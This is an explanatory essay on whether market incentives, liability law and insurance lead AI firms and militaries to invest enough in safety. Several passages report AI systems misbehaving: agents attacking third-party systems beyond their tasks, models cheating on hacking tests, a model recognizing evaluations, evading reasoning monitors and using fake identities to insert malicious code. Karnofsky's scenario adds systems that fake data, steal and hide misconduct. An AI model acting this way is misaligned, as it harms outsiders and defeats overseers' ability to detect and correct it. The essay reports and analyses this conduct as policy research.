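# Whether self-interest is enough to make companies and militaries keep investing in AI safety

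## The claim that self-interest will pay for AI safety

Safety investment in artificial intelligence is the money, staff, computing power and time that an organization spends to make accidents and misuse less likely or less harmful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers already make some of this investment voluntarily. Some writers expect any organization that its own AI system can hurt to pay for protection, because protection costs less than an accident. Others expect voluntary spending to stay well below what the rest of society would want, because organizations are competing with rivals, accidents also harm outsiders, and the worst accidents are rare.

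### The companies and the armed forces

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general AI models of their day and sell access to them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A single general model can write, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Many of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as humans.

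Safety work begins with testing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, also includes judging a system's social effects before release and being willing to delay or abandon a project that fails the tests. Much of the research is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, and some is on protecting models from theft and misuse.

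Militaries use AI to steer drones, follow targets and coordinate swarms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that commanders also increasingly rely on it for broader tactical decisions. Jamming pushes militaries toward more autonomy, because a drone that needs a radio link to a human pilot is useless once the link fails.

### The case for relying on self-interest

The argument is short enough to write out:

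1. A badly controlled AI system can cost its owner customers, money, equipment or soldiers.
2. Spending on safety can reduce those losses by more than it costs.
3. The owner knows this, and cares about its own losses even if it cares about nothing else.
4. So the owner will spend on safety.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't require goodwill. It also seems to fit AI better than most products. A car without airbags still drives, but an AI system that ignores its instructions fails at what the customer bought it to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), predicting that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect market forces to be enough in many cases and want regulation to fill the gaps. Their analysis excludes military AI.

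If anything, an army has more to fear from a disobedient machine than a firm does, because the machine may be carrying explosives among the army's own troops. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear weapons, observes that the destructive power of these weapons makes officers and policymakers cautious about automating their use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities in general.

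Leopold Aschenbrenner made the sharpest version of this argument in his 2023 post *Want to win the AGI race?*, written for readers who have no patience with talk of safety and just want to build AGI first, or want America to build it before China does. He told them that alignment could well be the "binding constraint" on deployment, meaning the one limit that holds it back, so that loosening any other achieves nothing. A company in this position gains little from a still more capable model, since it cannot deploy the one it has.

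Alignment could become the binding constraint for two reasons, one technical and one social. The technical reason is that current methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people cannot judge, say, 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. A company that cannot tell whether its model will break the law can hardly deploy it across the economy. The social reason is that the public could come to take AGI seriously very quickly. Aschenbrenner recalled that people seemed to be ignoring COVID-19 in February 2020, yet lockdowns followed within weeks. He expected governments, newspapers, employees and company boards to wake up to AGI in the same way. Their response might be clumsy, but it would still stop a system that experts gave a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as a drug regulator would reject a medicine with that level of risk.

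In a footnote to the post, Aschenbrenner wrote that if doubts about safety turn out to be a big barrier to deployment in only half of all possible futures, that is enough to make alignment extremely valuable commercially. Let *V* be the profit from deploying the system and *p* the chance that society blocks it unless the company can show that it is safe. A convincing alignment solution is then worth about *p* × *V* to the company, or half the profit if *p* = 0.5. The number of people a failure would harm can affect this value only by changing *p*, through how strongly people react to the danger.

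So the argument depends more on an alert public than on the accident. It is also advice rather than a forecast. In the same post, Aschenbrenner complained that "nobody is on the ball" and that the companies' plans for aligning superhuman systems amounted to improvising and hoping. If he was right, the incentive already existed in 2023 and the companies were not acting on it, which casts some doubt on the third step above, that the owner knows its own interest.

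On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Aschenbrenner's *Want to win the AGI race?* objected that companies will solve the problems they must solve in order to sell, and may then mistake a system that merely appears safe for one that is. Another defended the argument, saying that the pressure it describes comes from governments, the media and perhaps industry standards as well as ordinary customers, and that these could require tests that a superficially well-behaved model would fail. The two disagree about how soon governments and the public will recognize the danger, and how good their tests will be when they do.

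### The case that self-interest falls short

Askell and colleagues accept much of this argument. Unsafe products lose buyers, damage reputations and invite lawsuits and regulation, and if everyone had perfect information and markets worked well, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety. They doubt that these conditions hold. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software. Developers may also misjudge the risk, and an overconfident company will invest too little without meaning to. Many of the people harmed will be neither customers nor shareholders. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

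On this view, competition makes matters worse when coming first is worth much more than coming second. A company that moves staff from safety to speed improves its own chances and lowers everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. In this race to the bottom, each company cuts safety for fear of losing to the others. They end up in roughly the places they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. Each would have preferred an agreement to maintain safety, but none could maintain it alone without falling behind.

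Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, in which case there is no point in racing. They call treating companies as pure profit-seekers a kind of "worst case scenario", since the people who run them mostly care about not hurting anyone. Drug companies are also a problem for the argument, because they value speed too but have not raced to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. If that is right, the drug industry shows what self-interest can do once rules have shaped it, which is a weaker claim than the one in the numbered argument.

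*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies the argument to war. It describes hypothetical military leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, and that refraining brings a 99% chance of losing a war. Such leaders may rationally accept the 10% risk. The figures are illustrations, not estimates. If automation removes the danger of defeat and losing control means extinction, automating has the lower expected loss as long as the leaders consider extinction less than about ten times as bad as defeat (0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9). People who regard defeat as the end of their nation may well see it that way, but people in uninvolved countries have no reason to, because they would survive the defeat but not the extinction.

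The leaders in this example know their own system could hurt them, and they go ahead anyway. The argument from self-interest doesn't rule this out, because leaders can spend on safety but spend very little when the alternative looks worse. For companies, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Ford Pinto, which Ford rushed to market with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. A jury later held Ford liable. Hendrycks and colleagues also quote an internal email in which the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry, at that moment, about things that could be fixed later.

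Some people inside the frontier companies doubt that self-interest is enough. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, an essay written in a personal capacity in June 2025, Boaz Barak of OpenAI concludes that market pressure alone is unlikely to produce enough investment in AI safety. Barak reaches this conclusion despite believing that alignment is solvable and that market incentives for safety exist. Barak also sees some benefit in competition, because it gives companies a reason to release their models, which lets outsiders find the faults, while a monopolist might keep its best models to itself.

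Barak gives two reasons. Companies want to be first to market, and many of the dangers are tail risks, rare but very damaging events that can take years to appear and are expensive even to measure. The worry is more about partial success than total failure. A model may be profitable and aligned well enough to deploy, yet have faults that are discovered too late, and then "it is society at large that will bear the cost". This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument, because an alert public that can block a dangerous-looking system has much less reason to block one that looks fine.

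In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slower AI race, as the Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, answered that companies that want to slow down can do so without anybody's approval. Amodei replied that companies would need at least a waiver from competition law to slow down together, because the authorities could otherwise treat it as collusion. Sacks's answer works if slowing down is in each company's interest whatever the others do, whereas Amodei assumes it is in their interest only if the others slow down too.

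### Three kinds of failure

Some of this disagreement arises because people are talking about different kinds of accidents. The most familiar kind is everyday unreliability, such as when a model invents a source, writes faulty code or gives misleading advice (examples from CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). The customer notices, complains and may leave, so the company that caused the failure suffers fairly directly. The remark about AI too error-prone to make business sense fits this kind of accident best.

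Other accidents mainly hurt people who never bought the product. In 2026 a group of poorly monitored AI agents from OpenAI attacked another firm's computer systems in what OpenAI calls the "Hugging Face incident". According to the Hindustan Times, systems from several laboratories have independently attacked third parties. Such an accident may embarrass the developer, but the victim has to repair the damage. The developer has even less incentive to prevent harm that is spread thinly across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these conditions among the causes of underinvestment.

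Self-interest may also be too weak to prevent catastrophes that destroy the actor along with everyone else, even though no company profits from the end of the world. One such catastrophe is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop. A company can lose no more than it has, so a disaster that kills millions may cost it no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies may underweight catastrophic risks for this reason. Staying out of the race also does not protect a company if a rival causes the disaster. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes a model of competing AI companies that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn built on that premise. In some circumstances, the companies in the model keep racing even when they expect AGI to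 do more harm than good, because they would suffer the catastrophe in any case and might as well try to win.

Evidence about one kind of failure does not automatically apply to another. Chatbots have become more reliable, which shows that companies respond to complaints. It also shows that they will prevent a loss of control only if the same work serves both purposes. The reader who objected to Aschenbrenner's post doubted that it does, and even the reader who defended the post granted that a model aligned only on the surface could fool ordinary customers. Armed forces also face all three kinds of failure: a drone can miss its target, a strike can hit civilians, and a false alarm can start a nuclear war.

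### Three tests

The conclusion that an actor "will spend on safety" establishes very little, because spending a single dollar would make it true. It helps to ask three questions about each part of the argument.

A company or military has an incentive to invest in AI safety if it would lose something from a safety failure or gain something by preventing one, and is in a position to know this. Both sides agree that this incentive often exists.

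A self-interested actor spends on safety until the last dollar saves it a dollar of its own losses. Society would like it to continue until the last dollar saves a dollar of anyone's losses. The two amounts are equal only if the actor bears the whole cost of its accidents or collects the whole benefit of avoiding them. The gap can differ between companies in the same industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an industry in which one company supplies a language model and several others compete to sell products built on it. In the model, the competing sellers generally spent more on safety than would have maximized the industry's profit. The supplier could spend less than that, because part of the gain from its safety work went to others. For the largest dangers, society's stake is hard to estimate. *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* introduces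 the economist Chad Jones's framework for doing so with the example of airbags, for which drivers pay several hundred dollars to make death a little less likely. The essay concludes that society should spend a lot more on AI safety than it does now.

The incentive to invest in safety can be strong in the month after an accident and weak five years later, when nothing else has gone wrong, the budget is tight and a rival has just released a better model. Everyday failures renew the incentive because customers complain or leave. A danger that has never materialized produces no such feedback, so the people funding protection against it have to keep paying without seeing a benefit.

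## How much of an accident's cost falls on those who cause it

A company whose AI system does $10 billion of damage will usually lose less than that. Some victims never learn what caused their loss, others have signed contracts that stop them from suing, and the company may run out of money before paying everyone else. The company's borne share is the fraction of the total cost that falls on it. Economists use this fraction to work out how much a company that cares only about its own losses will spend on safety.

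### A model of care

Let *s* be the company's spending on safety, *D* the damage an accident would do, *p*(*s*) the probability of the accident and *b* the borne share. The company chooses the *s* that minimizes

*s* + *b* × *D* × *p*(*s*)

which is the cost of its precautions plus the loss it expects to suffer itself. Society bears all of the damage, so it would want the company to choose as though *b* were 1.

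Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage and has a 10% chance of happening if the company does nothing, and that every $50 million of safety spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The chance of an accident is then *p*(*s*) = 10% × exp(−*s*/50), where *s* is safety spending in millions of dollars. Further spending stops paying for itself at *s* = 50 × ln(*b* × *D* / 500), where *D* is the damage in millions of dollars and *b* is the share of it that the company bears. If *b* × *D* is $500 million or less, the company spends nothing.

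| Total damage | Company's own loss | Borne share | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected damage to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 1 | $150 million | 0.5% | $50 million |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | 0.2 | $69 million | 2.5% | $250 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | 0.05 | nothing | 10% | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 0.02 | $69 million | 2.5% | $2.5 billion |
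| $100 billion | $100 billion | 1 | $265 million | 0.05% | $50 million |

A company that bears a fifth of the damage spends nearly half as much on safety as society would want, but leaves five times as much risk. On this curve, a company that bears a share *b* of the damage and spends anything at all leaves 1/*b* times the risk that society would choose, so its safety budget understates the harm of bearing a small share. At a share of 0.05, the company spends nothing, even though the accident would still cost it half a billion dollars.

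Self-interest does well on this curve because the first dollars spent reduce the risk most, but some precautions can't be bought in small amounts. If the only effective precaution is a $250 million research program that removes the risk entirely, society should buy it, since the expected damage without it is $1 billion. A company with a borne share of 0.2 expects to lose only $200 million without the program, so it won't buy it.

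### Damage larger than the company

The share of the cost that a company bears also shrinks as accidents grow. Suppose a company has only $2 billion, so it loses that much in a $10 billion accident. If the damage rises to $100 billion, the company still loses $2 billion and still spends $69 million on safety, while the socially optimal spending rises to about $265 million.

Lawyers call a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. The standard analysis is the economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 can lose no more than that, so they treat an accident that costs other people $100,000 like one that costs $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that it should not build, because the plant could do billions of dollars of damage, and might then spend too little on running it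 safely.

How much a company pays for an accident also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less than due care, which in Shavell's model is the level of care that is best for society. Shavell showed that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful, because taking due care frees it from liability entirely. Take a company worth $4 billion that could cause the $10 billion accident. Under strict liability, it would spend $104 million on care and still expect to lose $50 million, for a total of $154 million. Under negligence, it would spend the full $150 million that due care requires, because spending less would leave it liable and cost it more overall. However, a court applying this rule has to know what due care is, and nobody has settled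 that for frontier models. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may take on projects whose risks to society outweigh their benefits.

The policy writer Dean Ball applied the judgment-proof problem to frontier AI companies in 2026. He imagined a malicious user carrying out a cyberattack with an Anthropic model and causing $5 trillion in damage. Anthropic, which he assumed was worth $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it had paid for all of it. Ball concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such harms if doing so costs money today.

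Ryan Baker quotes this passage in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (2026) and accepts its reasoning, but thinks "little" is imprecise because the incentive is capped rather than absent. Baker assumes that a $400 billion bill is enough to bankrupt an $800 billion company, since much of its market value is goodwill. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, society's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million. Baker then adds diminishing returns to safety spending, and the resulting figures fit a curve on which each additional $20 million cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. The company spends $13.3 million, while the best amount for society is $35.2 million.

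A company with less than a tenth of society's incentive therefore spends more than a third of what society would want it to. Baker is right that this is not negligible. A narrower version of Ball's point still holds: once a disaster is large enough to ruin the company, making it ten times larger does not make the company spend more. The company in Baker's example also leaves 12.5 times as much risk as society would accept.

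Baker's cap is probably too low. If a $400 billion bill makes an $800 billion company worthless, its shareholders have lost $800 billion, however much the victims collect. Counting that full loss would raise the company's safety spending to about $19 million on Baker's curve. Further growth in the company's value would add little. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, which would raise spending by less than another $2 million. Baker also considers the possibility that a dollar companies are forced to spend buys only half as much safety as one they spend willingly. In that case, closing the gap by regulation would cost more and leave more damage.

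### When the accident would kill the people in charge

Bankruptcy protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, but it doesn't protect an executive from dying in the accident. A founder might own a tenth of the $2 billion company and value staying alive at $1 billion. This founder would pay only a tenth of any safety spending but could lose both the shares and their life. Faced with the $100 billion accident, the founder would want the company to spend about $159 million on safety, which is more than twice what the other shareholders would want but still well short of $265 million.

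The gap is far wider if the accident would kill everyone. Even if each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, society would want about $830 million of spending, which on the same curve lowers the risk to below 1 in 100 million. The founder still stops at $159 million and accepts a risk of about 0.4%, because a person has only one life to lose however many others die. Adam Smith observed in 1759 that a man who would lose sleep over losing his little finger would snore soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economics teacher, bases a classroom scenario on Smith's example and argues that even strong supporters of free markets should worry about how markets handle a risk of extinction.

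The founder's calculation also leaves out what the founder hopes to gain. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal downside of taking such a risk can be small compared with the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future, and smaller still if others would take the risk anyway. Someone who expects advanced AI to bring great wealth or cure a fatal disease may readily accept a 0.4% chance of death.

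Financial markets cannot make up for this. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its share prospectus, according to *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware). But investors have little reason to pay less for a share because of the risk of a disaster that nobody would survive, since every other investment would become worthless too.

### Lawsuits and the contracts that avoid them

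Most attempts to make those who cause an accident bear more of its cost start with the courts, and companies try to reduce their share again by contract. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a major AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one may accept the liability and then turn out to be unable to pay damages.

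Several proposals in the United States would limit such contracts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, the AI LEAD Act would hold developers liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and would make contract terms that unreasonably limit this liability unenforceable. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law that would impose strict liability on frontier developers, allow class actions and ban forced arbitration. It would leave existing negligence law in place, but a developer that took due care would still have to pay under strict liability, so it would lose the special reward for carefulness that Shavell found.

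Outsiders who never signed a contract may instead have to show that the developer did something wrong. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, OpenAI had not told them to. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. Congress has not passed the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

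A liability clause of this kind would raise the share of the cost that the developer bears in an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI can easily afford. It would barely raise that share for a $5 trillion cyberattack, because a court cannot collect more than the developer has. The SAFE AI Act's civil penalties may matter more for an accident that large. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises these penalties for companies that violate the act. A company would pay them while it is still solvent and before anyone is hurt. How much more careful they would make companies depends on the size of the fines and on how many violations inspectors catch.

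Criminal law can also impose penalties beyond the value of a company's assets, because a prison sentence does not depend on what the offender owns. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, could bring both civil and criminal liability for people who build or run agents that hack something.

Some legislators want developers to bear a smaller share of an accident's cost instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. In the model of care, a company that met these conditions would have almost no financial reason to go beyond them. Armed forces already have a good deal of protection from liability. US law,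 for example, bars damages claims over the military's combat activities in wartime.

Greater liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", because society relies heavily on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own models. An internal report that can help engineers fix a fault can also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or neutral experts to check, before any accident, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

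### Punitive damages for near misses

Because nobody can collect damages from an insolvent company after a catastrophe, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts collect earlier, from companies whose systems cause smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages to ordinary compensation to cover the catastrophic risk the company had been running. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement.

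In Baker's example, the company faces only $40 million of society's $500 million expected loss, so its calculations leave out $460 million. Suppose the faults that could lead to the $5 trillion attack also have a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident first. If the court adds $46 billion to the damages for that accident, the company's expected loss rises by 1% of $46 billion, which is the missing $460 million. An $800 billion company could probably pay the extra $46 billion.

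If the chance of a smaller accident is only 0.1%, the punitive damages have to be $460 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. So the proposal works only if smaller accidents are fairly common compared with the catastrophe and the same precautions prevent both. A company that learned to avoid the small accidents without addressing the cause of the large one could avoid the damages and still cause the catastrophe.

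One practical obstacle is that somebody has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, and with billions of dollars at stake, both sides will hire experts to push the estimate up or down. Another is that the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. For an accident that did $1 billion of harm, $46 billion would be 46 times the compensation.

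AI companies have already had accidents that might count as near misses. Dickinson Wright recounts that RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, paused new signups in May 2026 during an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later traced the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Ordinary compensation for such an interruption would be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Under Weil's rule, the court would also consider how much damage the same agents could have done elsewhere.

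### Insurance

An insurer might pay for a catastrophe that a company cannot, but Shavell's 1986 paper explains why the company may not want insurance. If someone with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of liability cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. People who dislike risk may still buy cover if their assets are large enough, but those who care only about average returns never will.

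A law can require companies to carry liability insurance. If the insurer can see how careful a company is and sets the premium to match the full expected damage, the company chooses as though it bore the whole cost of an accident (*b* = 1). If the insurer can't see this, the premium is the same whatever the company does, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Shavell draws this distinction in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and adds that such requirements can keep parties with few assets out of an activity even when they should take part. In AI, these could be universities or small startups.

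Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a nuclear plant, where an insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Frontier AI companies take both kinds of precaution. An insurer can confirm that a company secures its model weights, the files that contain the trained model, but will find it much harder to judge how good the company's alignment research is.

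Lawyers who study AI disagree about how much insurers would help. According to one post from LawAI, a research institute, insurers protect their own money by encouraging precautions. Car insurers, for example, run training programs, record how customers drive and have invested in better headlights. According to another LawAI post, insurers are unlikely to model many of the most significant AI risks accurately or get their clients to take meaningful steps against them. Car insurers learned from millions of crashes, but insurers of frontier AI have no record of catastrophes to learn from. Cyber insurers also lacked data, according to EconoFact, and offered more cover as incidents accumulated. Waiting for incidents is a poor way to learn about AI catastrophes, because even one would be too many.

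Some insurers have been moving to limit their coverage of AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can absorb a large loss at one company, but thousands of companies may use the same model, and a single fault could lead them all to claim at once.

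When an insurance policy excludes harm caused by AI, the business using the AI faces the loss alone, which may make it choose its supplier more carefully. But the business also loses an insurer that might have inspected the system, and victims have less money to claim. A law requiring AI companies to carry insurance would not help much if nobody sold the cover. Nor would it help much if each company could buy the cover from an insurer it owned, because the money at risk would still be the company's.

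AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests using catastrophe bonds to cover losses that ordinary insurers cannot. Investors in these bonds receive interest, but if a specified disaster happens, their money goes toward the damage. They would demand more interest from a company that looked dangerous, which would give it a reason to look safer, and to become safer if investors could tell the difference. The existing market for catastrophe bonds, which mostly cover storms and earthquakes, is worth tens of billions of dollars. It would have to be many times larger to cover even a tenth of the damage from a $5 trillion attack.

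### Sharing the bill with rivals

The American nuclear industry has combined most of these devices since Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act and its later amendments require the operator of a large reactor to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This makes roughly $16 billion available, and the industry owes nothing beyond that unless Congress changes the law.

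Victims can therefore count on more money than a single utility might have, without having to prove negligence in a serious accident. But the cap also reduces the share of the damage that operators pay for. Congress did this deliberately, to persuade companies to build reactors at all. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion. If an American accident cost $100 billion, an operator with one reactor would contribute less than 0.2% of that amount to the pool. The operator would also lose its plant, which is probably the greater financial incentive to prevent an accident.

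A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would likewise make AI companies share the damages that one of them could not pay. Each company would then have a reason to monitor its rivals, because it would bear part of the cost of their catastrophes. The pool would be larger than any one company's assets, but it might still be too small. Lawfare cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, a thousand times what the nuclear pool can pay. Monitoring a rival also requires access to its work, and frontier AI companies have more to hide from one another than electric utilities that serve different regions.

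## When customers and investors reward safety

An unsafe product can cost a company money even if nobody sues, because customers can switch suppliers without having to prove negligence. If customers prefer AI systems that reliably follow instructions, a company can earn back its safety spending through sales.

### Alignment as a selling point

Customers and investors have rewarded safety work at least once on a large scale, with training from human feedback. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work on this method. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people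 preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

Customers have similar reasons to want well-behaved agents, since few people would keep using one that bought things without permission. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models in email, messaging, sales and other office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad result, such as an unauthorized purchase or leaked data, in 18.8% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%.

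Customers got a smaller improvement than these figures suggest, because OpenAI by default also gives its agents written rules on when to stop and ask the user for approval. With those rules, the rates were 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra, so the rules alone had already removed more than half of the older model's failures. OpenAI also made the tests deliberately hard, so neither set of figures predicts how often the models fail in ordinary use.

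OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the new model the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and compares it with its rivals. On one of OpenAI's computer-use tests, Astra misbehaved 2.4% of the time, while three of Anthropic's Claude models did so between 9.5% and 18.3% of the time. The announcement also uses the Hugging Face incident as a selling point. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a very difficult or impossible hacking task and can cheat by attacking something outside its target. Sol cheated 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed these tests and could easily have made them favor its own model, but it probably wouldn't advertise the results if it thought buyers didn't care about them.

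### Faults that customers don't notice

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines how this kind of progress could end badly. In the story, early customer-service systems give false information and insult people. Companies train them to stop, complaints fall, and some observers conclude that "the market takes care of it". Later systems do more ambitious work, and they fake data to make their research look successful or steal money when asked to earn it. Companies respond with the same kind of training, and the incidents become rarer again.

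But the training penalizes only the misbehavior that people catch. A system can avoid the penalty by not stealing, or by stealing only when nobody will find out, and the company's chart of incidents looks the same either way. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean because he was unusually good at hiding his doping. Karnofsky considers the details of his illustrative story very unlikely to come true, but its argument about incentives doesn't depend on them. A customer who sees fewer failures will pay more, whether the system has become honest or just better at avoiding detection.

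OpenAI's model Astra provides some evidence on each side. OpenAI built several of its tests after training ended, so Astra could not have learned the answers to them. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behavior on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks and found about half as many serious problems as with Sol. It regards these results as some evidence that Astra's good behavior extends to new situations.

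Others were less impressed, as Transformer reported when the model came out. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, thought the sudden fall of specific misbehaviors to almost zero looked like "whack-a-mole". The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra often recognized when it was being tested, and concluded that its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra invented fake identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. That result supports Greenblatt's suspicion that the underlying fault remains. It also shows that outside testers could still find the fault, so training had not taught the model to hide it perfectly.

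Astra became better behaved in ways that customers can see, but it also became harder to monitor, which most of them wouldn't notice. Monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Astra was better than Sol at evading them in tests where researchers asked it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, but it disclosed the problem and began monitoring the model's use of tools for all outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. Few customers would have noticed if OpenAI had skipped this monitoring, so it must have had reasons other than pleasing customers.

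Partly aligned models can still sell, so Barak argues in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* that companies should reach several nines of reliability (99.99%, say, instead of 99%) before they deploy models where failure matters. Customers may not pay for the later nines. Someone who gives an agent 100 tasks a month will see a failure about once every ten months if the agent is 99.9% reliable, and about once every eight years at 99.99%. Both rates will seem fine to most people. But if all customers together give the agent a billion tasks a day, the extra nine prevents 900,000 failures a day.

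Customers reward safety most reliably when failures are frequent, visible and traceable to the seller. Suppose a coding assistant makes 10,000 mistakes a year, and the seller loses $100 in profit each time a customer notices one and blames the seller. If the mistakes are obvious bugs that customers catch and trace to the seller 80% of the time, the seller loses $800,000 a year. If they are hidden security holes that customers trace back only 1% of the time, the seller loses $10,000, even if the holes do far more damage.

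How often disasters happen also matters, because customers learn from experience. If one product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance, their chances of going five years without one are 99.5% and 99.95%. A buyer who sees neither product cause a disaster in that time has learned almost nothing about which is safer.

### Airline crashes

Plane crashes are rare but very visible, and investigators usually find the cause. Economists have estimated how much crashes cost airlines by using event studies, which compare how a company's share price moved in the days after a piece of news with how it would normally have moved. Economists treat the difference as investors' estimate of the profits the company will lose.

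*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney 1989) divided 56 fatal accidents between 1964 and 1987 into 34 caused by pilot error and 22 for which the airline was not at fault. According to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of research on airline safety, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two after a pilot-error crash, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the other crashes, the estimated fall was about half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish an airline only for crashes that are its fault.

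Rose objected that the two groups of crashes were not statistically different from each other either. There were too few accidents to tell whether investors care about fault. A later study of aircraft manufacturers suggests that they do. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a manufacturer's shares typically fell by nearly 0.5% after a crash, and that the reaction differed strikingly depending on whether the manufacturer might be to blame.

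An airline's shareholders lose money after a fatal crash, but much less than the harm it causes. If a crash killed 100 people and each life were valued at $2 million, the harm would be $200 million, and shareholders would lose 11% to 16% of that, or about $22 million to $32 million. About $10 million of their loss would come from higher insurance premiums rather than from losing customers. The airline's existing insurance would cover most of the damage from the crash.

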